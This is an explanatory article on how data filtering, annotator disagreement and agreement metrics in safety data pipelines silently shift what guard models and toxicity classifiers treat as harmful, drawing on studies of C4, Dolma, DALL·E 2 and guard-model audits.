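# How quality filters in safety data pipelines can silently redefine what counts as harm

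## How a safety classifier comes to define harm

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether a piece of text or an image is harmful. Online platforms use these classifiers to moderate posts. AI developers use them to check users' prompts or a chatbot's replies, and call them guard models. To build a classifier, developers usually write a policy describing what counts as harmful, collect thousands of messages, have people or language models label each message under the policy, clean up the labeled data, and train the classifier on what remains.

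The cleaning consists of quality filters, meaning any steps that delete, relabel or reweight items or annotators to improve the dataset. For example, a filter might drop messages on which annotators disagree, or remove an annotator who often votes against the others. Developers have good reason to filter, because annotated data contains many clear mistakes. But filters also affect what the finished classifier flags, so they can shift the line between harmful and harmless even when the policy doesn't change.

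This is possible because the training data does not include the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a policy, and the classifier has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. Changing the examples therefore changes the policy the classifier infers.

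### One message through the pipeline

Suppose someone clearing out a dead relative's house finds letters from the 1950s, copies a sentence containing an ethnic slur into a chatbot, and asks what the writer meant by the word. The developer's policy prohibits "offensive language". Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, use this phrase as an example of unclear wording because it doesn't specify whether quoting such language for educational purposes breaks the rule.

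Five annotators read the message. Three mark it safe and two mark it harmful. Under a majority vote, the message enters the training set as safe, with no record of the two dissenting votes. If the developer keeps only messages with unanimous labels, this one is dropped. If the developer had earlier screened out annotators who seemed oversensitive, the dissenters might never have voted. A blocklist of slurs applied during collection would have removed the message before any annotator read it.

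Suppose the developer kept only messages on which all annotators agreed. Annotators tend to split on messages that quote a slur to ask about it, so the filter removes most of them. The slurs left in the training data then appear almost entirely in abusive messages that every annotator labeled harmful, so the classifier learns that the word itself signals harm. After release, another user asks about a slur in an old letter, and the classifier blocks the question. Most of the annotators would have allowed it, and the policy had never addressed such questions.

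So the pipeline contains three definitions of harm, and they can differ. The first is in the written policy. The second is in the labels, which record what particular annotators decided about particular messages. The third is the trained classifier's effective harm concept, which is the set of inputs it flags, regardless of the policy.

Labels diverge from policy because someone has to apply general words to a specific message. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) describes this process in terms from the social sciences. A team explicitly defines a concept, turns the definition into an instrument (here, guidelines and a labelling task), and applies the instrument to each item. At every stage, the result can diverge from the intended concept. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares annotators to judges, who must also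 decide cases that the written rules leave open.

Buyl and colleagues tried to measure this latitude. They took two public datasets in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot replies, and had the language model GPT-4o assess each pair against 21 principles. Where at least one principle favoured a reply and none favoured the other, the human choice went against the principles 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% of the time in a safety dataset from Peking University. These figures measure disagreement with GPT-4o's reading of the principles. They are not error rates, because the annotators had not worked from those 21 principles. GPT-4o's own rate, judged by the same readings, was below 1%. Anthropic had deliberately let its crowdworkers rely largely on their own intuitions about harmfulness, so some disagreement with any list drawn up later was to be expected.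 Still, the results show that such labels cannot be assumed to follow a sensible list of principles.

The gap between labels and classifier is clearest when the policy changes but the training method doesn't. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes models that were each trained under one of five versions of an image policy and tested under all five. A model fine-tuned on the version at one extreme ended up labelling everything safe. A model trained at the opposite extreme lost much of its accuracy on the two versions furthest from its own. Reinforcement learning on the same data generalised better than ordinary fine-tuning, so this rigidity comes partly from the training method and partly from the policy assumptions built into the labels.

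Some newer guard models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take the policy as an input each time they classify something. This reduces but doesn't end their dependence on labelled examples. OpenAI trained the internal system behind gpt-oss-safeguard by rewarding agreement with human experts' judgments, and reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. Policy-reading models are also slow and expensive to run. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the content they flag to its policy-reading model, which never reviews the messages they miss.

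### What a filter does to the training data

The effect of filtering has a compact description in probability. Let X be a message and Y its label, with Y=1 for harmful and Y=0 for safe. Let S=1 if the message survives filtering and S=0 if it doesn't. Without a filter, a classifier would learn from P(Y | X), the chance that a message of a given kind carries the label "harmful", and would meet each kind of message as often as P(X) dictates. With a filter, training has only the survivors:

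P(Y | X, S=1) and P(X | S=1).

Statisticians call the difference sample selection bias. Three things can happen as a result.

*Regions of input vanish.* A filter may remove nearly all messages of some kind, such as those that quote slurs. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, set out the standard repair, which weights each surviving example by

P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x, y).

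If a filter keeps one in ten slur-quoting messages and all other messages, the data can be corrected by weighting each surviving slur-quoting message ten times as heavily as the rest. The weighted data then matches the original on average. This repair works only if every kind of example has some chance of passing the filter. If a kind has no chance, there are no surviving examples to weight. The classifier will still classify such messages after release, but it will extrapolate from the most similar examples in its training data.

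*Labels change.* A filter can change P(Y | X) without altering a single label, if it deletes harmful and safe examples of the same kind at different rates. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y=1 | x, S=1) = P(Y=1 | x) × P(S=1 | x, Y=1) / P(S=1 | x).

Suppose 100 messages quote a slur, and 40 of them are labelled "harmful". A tool for finding annotation errors deletes 20 of those 40 as suspected mistakes and keeps the other 60 messages. Now 20 of the remaining 80 are labelled harmful, so the rate has dropped from 40% to 25%. Relabelling changes the rate more directly, by replacing the value of Y. In the case of the old letter, 40% of the annotators said "harmful", and a majority vote reduces that to zero.

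Filtering can shift the threshold at which a classifier labels a message harmful. Suppose a filter removes harmful examples at one rate and safe examples at another, and both rates are the same for every kind of message. Let k be the survival rate of harmful examples divided by that of safe ones. Filtering then multiplies the odds of "harmful" by k for every message. A classifier that flags anything above 50% on the filtered data will flag only messages whose original probability was above 1/(1+k). If k is one half, the threshold rises from 50% to about 67%, and messages between those values change from harmful to safe, even though the classifier may still rank all messages in the same order. Changing the class balance, the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples, has the same effect.

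Which of these changes occurs depends on what determines whether a message survives the filter. *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) lists four possibilities: chance, the input, the label, or both the input and the label. Random deletion only makes the dataset smaller. Deletion based on the input leaves the surviving labels intact but thins out or empties some regions of the input space. Deletion based on the label moves the threshold, and deletion based on both changes the apparent meaning of particular kinds of message. Cortes and colleagues show that when survival depends on the input alone, a team can estimate the weights from unlabelled text by counting how many messages of each kind went in and came out. When survival also depends on the label, the team needs the labels of the deleted items, which many pipelines throw away.

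### Agreement, reliability and validity

Teams need some way to tell whether their labels are any good, and most of them use inter-annotator agreement. The raw percentage of matching labels is misleading when most messages are safe, because two annotators who mark almost everything safe will match most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

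Here pₒ is the observed share of matching labels, and pₑ is the share to expect if each annotator handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose annotators A and B label 100 messages:

| | B: harmful | B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: harmful** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **A: safe** | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

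They match on 85 messages, so pₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would say "harmful" 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time and "safe" 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time, which makes pₑ 0.60. Kappa is therefore 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63.

Kappa values in real harm data vary widely. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three people judge whether each of nearly 3,000 Reddit comments might be toxic. Agreement ranged from 0.32 to 0.60 across six languages on Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two annotators. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites a hate speech dataset with a reported kappa of 0.982. Simple yes-or-no schemes tend to score higher than elaborate ones, so part of this spread reflects the form of the question. There is no settled threshold for "good" agreement.

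Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability (repeating the measurement gives the same result), but it can't establish validity (the measurement captures the intended concept). Two annotators who marked a message harmful whenever it contained a slur and safe otherwise would have a kappa of 1, yet they would flag the question about the old letter and pass a politely worded threat. Harvey and colleagues point out that annotators can agree because they share a flawed assumption or misread an instruction in the same way. The annotation managers interviewed for the study mostly knew this, but pursued high agreement anyway because outsiders expect to see it.

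*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares automated judges of chatbot answers. Two widely used guard models, Llama Guard and WildGuard, agreed with a kappa of 0.66, while the other pairs of safety judges reached only 0.47 and 0.48. But WildGuard's safety verdicts agreed just as well, at 0.67, with a measure of whether the answer was factually accurate. This may simply be because an accurate answer to a dangerous question is often dangerous. Even so, we evidently can't tell from a kappa in the high 0.60s which concept two raters share.

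Agreement can also rise because the concept has changed. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), annotators labelled 400 tweets with and without specific criteria for toxic language. Agreement was considerably higher with the criteria. But agreement between the two sets of labels was even lower than agreement among the labels made without criteria, which suggests that the criteria changed what annotators counted as toxic. Kappa doesn't measure whether the new concept was better, which is a matter of validity. Definitions don't always have this effect. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), 56 participants judged tweets, some using Twitter's definition of hate speech and some using their own opinion. The definition seems to have changed very little, since agreement was very low in both groups, with no consistent gain from the definition, and the two groups'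 ratings correlated at about 0.9.

Unreliable and invalid measures need different repairs, as *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) explains for measures of bias in language models. An unreliable measure may be based on a sound idea and need only better execution, but more careful execution will not fix an invalid measure, which may already be measuring something else well.

### Why annotators disagree

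Whether a filter improves a dataset depends on what caused the disagreement it removes. Label noise, meaning labels that are wrong by the dataset's own standard, is worth removing. But a disputed item, which competent annotators label differently, may contain no error. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement, and each needs a different response.

Operational failure means that an annotator misunderstood the task or did it badly. The examples come from DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. Annotators were supposed to rate the chatbot's replies, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded well. Better training and quality control are the right response, and a filter that catches such labels removes errors.

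Policy ambiguity means that the policy's wording supports more than one reading. In some DICES conversations, the chatbot changed the subject when a user said something objectionable. The experts' reference label was "safe", but some annotators chose "unsafe" because they thought letting the remark pass amounted to accepting it. The policy didn't specify whether deflection is enough. The remedy is to clarify the policy. Deleting the dissenting labels instead treats deflection as safe without anyone having decided that it is.

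Value pluralism means that annotators understand the task and the policy but still hold different views of harm. More training or expertise will not remove this disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists failed to reach reliable consensus on whether chatbot responses were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes the split to their differing professional frameworks. Pluralism requires deliberation about whose views the classifier should reflect, and how.

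Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and pluralism are often hard to tell apart. A developer could clarify the policy by adding that users may quote a slur to ask about it. The developer would then end the ambiguity over the old letter by siding with three annotators against two.

How much disagreement comes from each source is hard to say in general. Schouten and colleagues reviewed the disagreements in a small part of their data, asking what each comment implied and about whom. Outright error affected between 2% and 21% of comments, depending on the question. Many of the other differences were compatible answers, and most of the rest came from defensible differences in interpretation. The review covered only 47 English comments, all of which the annotators already agreed on the toxicity of, and the annotators classified their own disagreements. It is therefore weak evidence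 about disputes over whether a comment is harmful, but it does count against treating every mismatch as a mistake.

Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated all low agreement as annotator error, rejected large numbers of workers and refused to pay them. If the instructions were ambiguous, the next group of workers will disagree too. Using models as annotators doesn't eliminate disagreement either. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label a public safety dataset, each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of the samples.

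### Why the change is silent

Running a filter doesn't change the policy, so a reviewer who compares this year's policy with last year's will find no difference. The usual quality figures, however, improve. Deleting the 15 messages in the table above on which A and B differ raises kappa from 0.63 to 1, though neither annotator has become more careful. The share of harmful messages, which was 30% by A's count and 25% by B's, falls to 20 in 85, or about 24%. The deletion also removes every message from which the classifier could have learned where the boundary lies.

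The classifier's scores improve in the same way. Developers commonly report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags). *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) sorted offensive-language test data by how much annotators agreed, and F1 dropped sharply as agreement fell. Test data normally comes from the same pipeline as training data, so a filter that removes disputed items from both will raise F1 even if the classifier is no better.

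The same experiments also provide the best argument for filtering, which is that clean examples help a classifier learn. Training on items with high or mild agreement gave better results in every case, including on the most disputed test items. On those items, adding mildly disputed examples to the unanimous ones raised F1 from 0.552 to 0.574. But F1 on a disputed item measures how well the classifier matches a single label that some competent annotators rejected, so the gain can't show that the label was right.

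An outside benchmark might catch the shift if its makers had handled disagreement differently, but mostly they haven't. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 94% acknowledge uncertainty, but that efforts to reduce it consist largely of voting schemes and agreement metrics. Only 38% explicitly ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

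Documentation rarely shows what filtering removed. A team that filters has to choose a measure of quality and a cut-off, and whether to drop single items or everything a given annotator produced. Harvey and colleagues found that published studies leave out many of these choices, and that teams often treat them as defaults rather than decisions. Someone who downloads the finished dataset gets the policy, the labels and perhaps a kappa, but no count of the messages about old letters that it contained before filtering.

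## Selecting text with blocklists and toxicity classifiers

The first filters in a pipeline run before any person reads the text. A team building a safety dataset may use a word list or an automatic toxicity score to choose which messages to send to annotators. AI developers also filter the web pages used in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model first learns language. Many guard models are language models later fine-tuned on labelled examples, so they first learned from text that the pretraining filters kept. Most published evidence on word lists and toxicity scores comes from pretraining, and it applies to guard models only indirectly.

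At this stage nobody has labelled anything, so whether a text is kept depends only on the text itself. In principle, a team could therefore correct for the removed texts by reweighting those that remain. But this doesn't work for a blocklist, because it removes every text containing a listed word and leaves none to reweight.

### Word lists, scores and thresholds

The bluntest filters drop whole websites. OSCAR, a multilingual collection of web pages, based its adult-content filter on a list of about 3.7 million web addresses, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). Schools usually use this list to control what pupils can open, so rules for children's browsing now affect which text is used to train language models.

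Google's C4, a large corpus of English web text, left out every page containing any word from a list meant to catch offensive language, now often called the Shutterstock list by researchers. The list includes slurs, but also "sex" and "porn". Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) note in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that it was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A crude list is sensible for autocomplete, since a user who gets no suggestion can finish typing. Deleting a page from a corpus does more damage, because everything else on the page is lost too.

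Toxicity classifiers give each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the team deletes texts that score above a threshold. The classifiers have to be small and fast enough to process trillions of words. A popular kind, FastText, learns a vector of numbers for each word or short word sequence, averages the vectors in a text, and passes the average to a linear classifier. Averaging discards most of the word order, so a sentence that quotes an insult can score about the same as one that insults someone.

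The threshold matters as much as the classifier. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team trained two FastText classifiers on a public set of labelled online comments, one to detect hate and the other to detect sexual or other "not safe for work" content. On web sentences, a threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5 to 7.3% of the text, while a threshold of 0.0004, meant to catch even slightly toxic sentences, removed 29.1 to 34.9%. Small test models did better on general benchmarks with filtering than without, and the stricter threshold generally worked better. The team still chose 0.4 because the stricter threshold would have left too few tokens, so the amount of text available determined the cutoff for what counted as too toxic to keep. The team planned to start with more web text next time and filter more strictly.

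Other teams chose their thresholds for different reasons. *DataComp* (2023), a collection of captioned images, discarded a sample if its caption scored above 0.1 in any of seven categories, such as insult or threat. It chose 0.1 because a lower threshold flagged many more harmless captions. Scores aren't comparable across classifiers, so a threshold of 0.1 on one may be more lenient than 0.4 on another.

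*Apertus* (2025) describes a relative rule under which developers removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. This makes the data loss predictable but lets the meaning of "toxic" vary by language. Suppose 1% of Polish pages and 10% of Dutch pages were toxic, and the classifier ranked them perfectly. The rule would delete four harmless Polish pages for every toxic one, and keep half of the toxic Dutch pages.

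### What C4 and DALL·E 2 lost

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version built without its word list to see what the list had removed. They sampled 100,000 of the excluded documents and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics.

The list also affected some groups more than others. Of the identity terms tested, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to coincide with removal. In a hand-checked sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" documents were inoffensive or non-sexual, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled removals were therefore correct by the list's own standard, though the sample is small. The list also removed 42% of documents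 in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. These dialect labels came from a statistical model trained on tweets, which may be less reliable on web pages. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists at all to build web corpora.

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with images in 2022. Before training its image generator DALL·E 2, it used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures, and set the thresholds to catch nearly all of them even though this produced many false alarms. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that a developer can always teach a model more later, but it is much harder to remove what the model has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate the content policy.

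When asked for "a ceo", an earlier model trained on the filtered images drew almost only men, while the same model trained on unfiltered images favoured men less strongly. OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering and found that "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. Two causes probably combined to produce this difference. The original images may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been biased.

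The repair was to reweight the surviving images. OpenAI trained a second classifier to guess whether an image x came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each surviving image the weight

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).

If the classifier is given equal numbers of images from each dataset, this ratio equals P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x), where S=1 means that an image survived filtering. This is the standard correction for sample selection bias.

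OpenAI deliberately kept this second classifier weak, so that it would recognise broad categories of image without learning the filter's exact rule. The filter's decision on any particular image is fixed, so a perfect classifier would have given every surviving image a survival probability of 1, and therefore the same weight. Reweighting works only when the categories are broad enough to include both surviving and deleted images. After the correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. But the extra weight goes to the pictures of women that the filter had passed, so the kinds it had removed are still missing.

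According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery for DALL·E 3 and added narrower ones for subcategories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful images. These changes enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

### Different filters remove different harms

Few developers now publish enough for outsiders to repeat such comparisons. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight kinds of strategy for keeping harmful text out of pretraining. These include word lists, toxicity classifiers, unpublished company policies, and using only trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Most of the recent reports describe their strategy only in general terms, and some, including those on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, don't mention one at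 all.

Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with about 103,000 English documents in each sample. They matched the people named in the text to a database of 10.8 million individuals and measured how many mentions each filter removed for people of each gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

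| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
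| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed women's names at higher rates than men's, though the absolute losses were small. Some of this gap comes from the filters removing text they were meant to remove. Among the Western women whose names they removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. A team may well want to remove that text, but doing so leaves less text about women in its corpus.

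The filters also disagreed about what to remove. The Shutterstock list mostly caught pornography, while Hatebase, a list of slurs, caught racist and misogynist terms along with some harmless phrases, including "married to", which was among its five most frequent matches. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Two teams could both report removing toxic text even if they had removed largely different sentences.

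The last two filters in the table keep documents that resemble a "high-quality" source. Developers don't design them to detect harm, and both kept a larger share of the sentences that the other filters flagged as harmful than of all sentences. The OpenWebText version (trained on pages that Reddit users had upvoted) kept 69.3% of the flagged sentences and 55% of all sentences. The Wikipedia version kept about 90% of the flagged sentences and 85% of all sentences.

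### Guard models and a list of sexual words

Guard models are far larger than FastText classifiers and take account of word order and context, so their results should differ from those of a word list. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested this in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), an audit that ran seven systems on Common Crawl sentences mentioning a gender or a place of origin. Four were pretraining filters: the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a model retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The other three were guard models of about eight billion parameters each: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which comes from an academic safety benchmark.

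All three guard models agreed with the Shutterstock list of sexual words well beyond chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 for Llama Guard and 0.50 for both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard model. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but only 0.34 and 0.30, respectively, with Meta's Llama Guard. On these sentences, both models therefore agreed more with the Shutterstock list than with Llama Guard.

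This correlation has two possible explanations. The guard models may have learned to treat sexual vocabulary as a sign of harm, or web sentences with such words may mostly be pornography and advertisements for sex, which the guard models' policies prohibit. In the second case, even a guard model that classified every sentence by its meaning would agree with the list much of the time, so kappa can't distinguish between the two explanations.

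Stranisci and colleagues next compared how often each system flagged sentences about different groups:

| System | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% |
| Hatebase list | 3.5% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 20.5% | 23.0% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
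| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

The guard models and the Shutterstock list all flagged transgender mentions at 1.5 to 1.8 times the rate of cisgender ones. The other three filters, Hatebase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, did not. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guard models over-flag marginalised groups, but their figures don't support that for these three. Qwen3Guard's rates are high partly because the audit counted its third verdict, "controversial", as unsafe.

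These rates also cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, not web text in general. Llama Guard's 38.1% rate applies to the transgender mentions in that set, and its rate across all transgender mentions could be much lower.

This way of choosing sentences could also produce much of the gap by itself. In the flagged set, 76.8% of the transgender sentences contain a word from the Shutterstock list, compared with 48.5% of the cisgender ones. A guard model that flagged 89% of sentences with a listed word and 1% of the others, regardless of gender, would flag about 69% of the transgender sentences and 44% of the cisgender ones, almost exactly Qwen3Guard's figures. Rates of about 61% and 7% would reproduce MD-Judge's figures. For Llama Guard, the same mechanism could explain at most three quarters of the gap. To find out whether the guard models flag sentences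 because they mention a transgender person, researchers would have to compare transgender and cisgender sentences that contain the same listed words.

If a guard model reacts to identity terms, its developer needs more harmless examples that mention transgender people. If it reacts instead to sexual vocabulary, the developer needs harmless text that uses that vocabulary, such as sex education and medical advice, which filters like C4's word list remove.

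The audit's most extreme results were for sentences mentioning Central America. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of them, compared with 26.2% of sentences mentioning other regions. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% and the Shutterstock list 99.3%, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. Rates so close to 100% could come from a few websites repeating the same sexual advertisement. The confidence intervals treat every sentence as independent, so they wouldn't reflect this repetition.

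The guard models also labeled as unsafe some of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, from 3,921 to 10,800 depending on the model, or roughly 1.5 to 4%. About two thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters covers. Three quarters of MD-Judge's fell under "representation and toxicity", which three of the filters do target. These sentences may not all be harmful. The guard models received each one as if a user had typed it into a chatbot, which is an odd way to judge an isolated line from a web page.

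Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about scraping rough skin off a wart to examine it, but an annotator wanted to keep it because people with warts might need the information. Practical information was the most common reason for keeping a sentence (76 cases), followed by political viewpoints (54).

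These percentages are not reliable error rates. The audit deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, where at least one system is likely to look wrong. The annotators saw single sentences without the rest of the page. They also had to weigh the harm of removing a text against the harm of keeping it, whereas the guard models only classified inputs as safe or unsafe. A person can reasonably call a sentence unsafe as a chat message and still want it in a training corpus.

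The two students also differed from each other. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but because both kept most sentences, they would have matched about 72% of the time by chance, and kappa was only 0.46. In their comments on advertisements for sex work, they marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences turned sex workers into commodities, and 22 for keeping because deletion would make sex workers invisible. With only two annotators, the study can show that people may disagree strongly with automatic filters, but not where most people would draw the line.

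### Ten thousand labels for 600 billion tokens

Some newer pipelines replace the word list with scores from a language model. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 models score 10,000 web texts for safety, trained a small classifier on the scores, and used it in filtering 600 billion tokens, or 60 million tokens for every labelled text. At this ratio, a quirk in how the labelling model scores one kind of text can affect millions of pages, and nobody will have looked at more than a few of them.

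The scoring prompt defines harm broadly. Scores run from 0 to 5, and only text suitable for everyone, including children, gets a 0. Mild swearing gets a 1. A brief, indirect mention of politics or religion gets a 2, as does mild medical advice without a disclaimer. A brief mention of weapons, self-harm or crime gets a 3. This scale may be reasonable for classroom material, but much ordinary journalism would score above 0.

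Several later choices made the filter stricter. Maini and colleagues scored each text with both the small classifier and a prompted language model, then kept the higher score, to let as little unsafe text as possible into the safe portion. This also caused more false alarms on texts that should have scored 0. If each system wrongly flagged 5% of harmless texts and their mistakes were independent, the pair would wrongly flag nearly 10%.

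Earlier filters also affected the classifier's training data. Besides 9,000 toxic examples, the data included 30,000 texts from FineWeb, a public web corpus. Most of these served as safe examples, since many had already passed simple toxicity filters. If those filters had removed harmless pages containing crude words, such words would have appeared mainly in the toxic examples, many of which came from the message board 4chan. One team's blocklist can therefore affect another team's classifier, even if the second team never uses one.

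Checking against the labelling model caught some errors. The team tried a Llama model as a scorer, and it gave a 4 to a student's article about home-made robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. The article had joked about the sun destroying the earth. GPT-4o rated it safe, and the team chose a different scorer. But the held-out labels for comparing classifiers came from GPT-4o-mini, so a high score meant agreement with that model. Llama Guard and an older profanity filter did poorly on this test. They may be bad filters, or they may define harm more narrowly than a scale that penalises passing mentions of religion.

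Filtering made the finished model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data, gave them ordinary safety training, fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems, and then measured how often they complied. The model trained on unfiltered text complied 38.8% of the time, while the model trained only on texts scoring 0 complied 43.8% of the time, probably because a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn to recognise it. Adding rewritten versions of moderately unsafe texts, which explained why the content was sensitive, reduced the rate to 33.6%, and adding examples of refusals reduced it to 25.1%.

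### Why weapons information is easier to filter than toxicity

The best case for filtering comes from work on narrower targets. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They scored every document with a small fine-tuned classifier, deleted those that scored above a threshold, and trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered datasets of equal size.

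The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge correctly, and the filtered model answered 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the advantage over guessing from 8.7 points to 5.8, a relative drop of 33%. The absolute drop was only 2.9 points, and the unfiltered model did little better than guessing to begin with. Performance did not decline significantly on general knowledge, prose or code, or on ordinary chemistry and biology, where an overly broad filter would do the most damage.

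O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, obtained a more durable effect for biological threats. They also used a blocklist, but in one version of their pipeline, documents with at least two listed terms went to a classifier trained partly on expert-labelled biology texts, and only those it flagged were removed. In the data for the last phase of training, the blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of documents. The classifier cleared almost half of these, reducing the share removed to 4.96%. Models trained on the filtered data still had little knowledge of biological threats after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat text, and their general abilities showed no measurable loss. Both results held even for the version that removed every document the blocklist caught.

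O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the method works here but does little against toxicity because knowledge is easier to filter out than propensities. A laboratory technique consists of precise facts found in a small number of documents, so a model that hasn't read them can't easily work it out. Rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a harmful request, requires no special facts, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. This explanation fits both their results and the rise in harmful compliance that Maini and colleagues saw after filtering, but it remains a hypothesis.

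The effects of a toxicity filter are also harder to measure. A team that removes weapons information can test the model on dangerous questions and on ordinary biology to see whether the filter cut too little or too much. The results don't depend on anyone's view of what is offensive. Toxicity has no comparable test because, as *Dolma* notes, it has no single definition. Definitions vary with the task and with the identities and beliefs of the people who write and apply them. A team that checks a toxicity filter against another toxicity classifier learns only how much the two agree.

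Context also matters less for a technical hazard than for a slur. A working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous whether it appears in a textbook or a threat, but the harm a slur does depends on who uses it, to whom and why. Pretraining filters usually have only the page itself to indicate the speaker and audience, and sentence-level filters have even less.

Even narrow hazards have disputed boundaries. Much of virology is useful to both vaccine researchers and attackers, and O'Brien and colleagues used an existing benchmark as their target instead of deciding for themselves what counts as hazardous. Chen and colleagues found that a good score on test documents didn't guarantee a good filter. Their most accurate classifier, a large model following a written definition of the hazard, reached an F1 of 0.96 on documents generated by a language model. But when they added it as a second check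 after the small classifier, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the generated ones, and that a short prompt couldn't define harm as well as labelled examples could.

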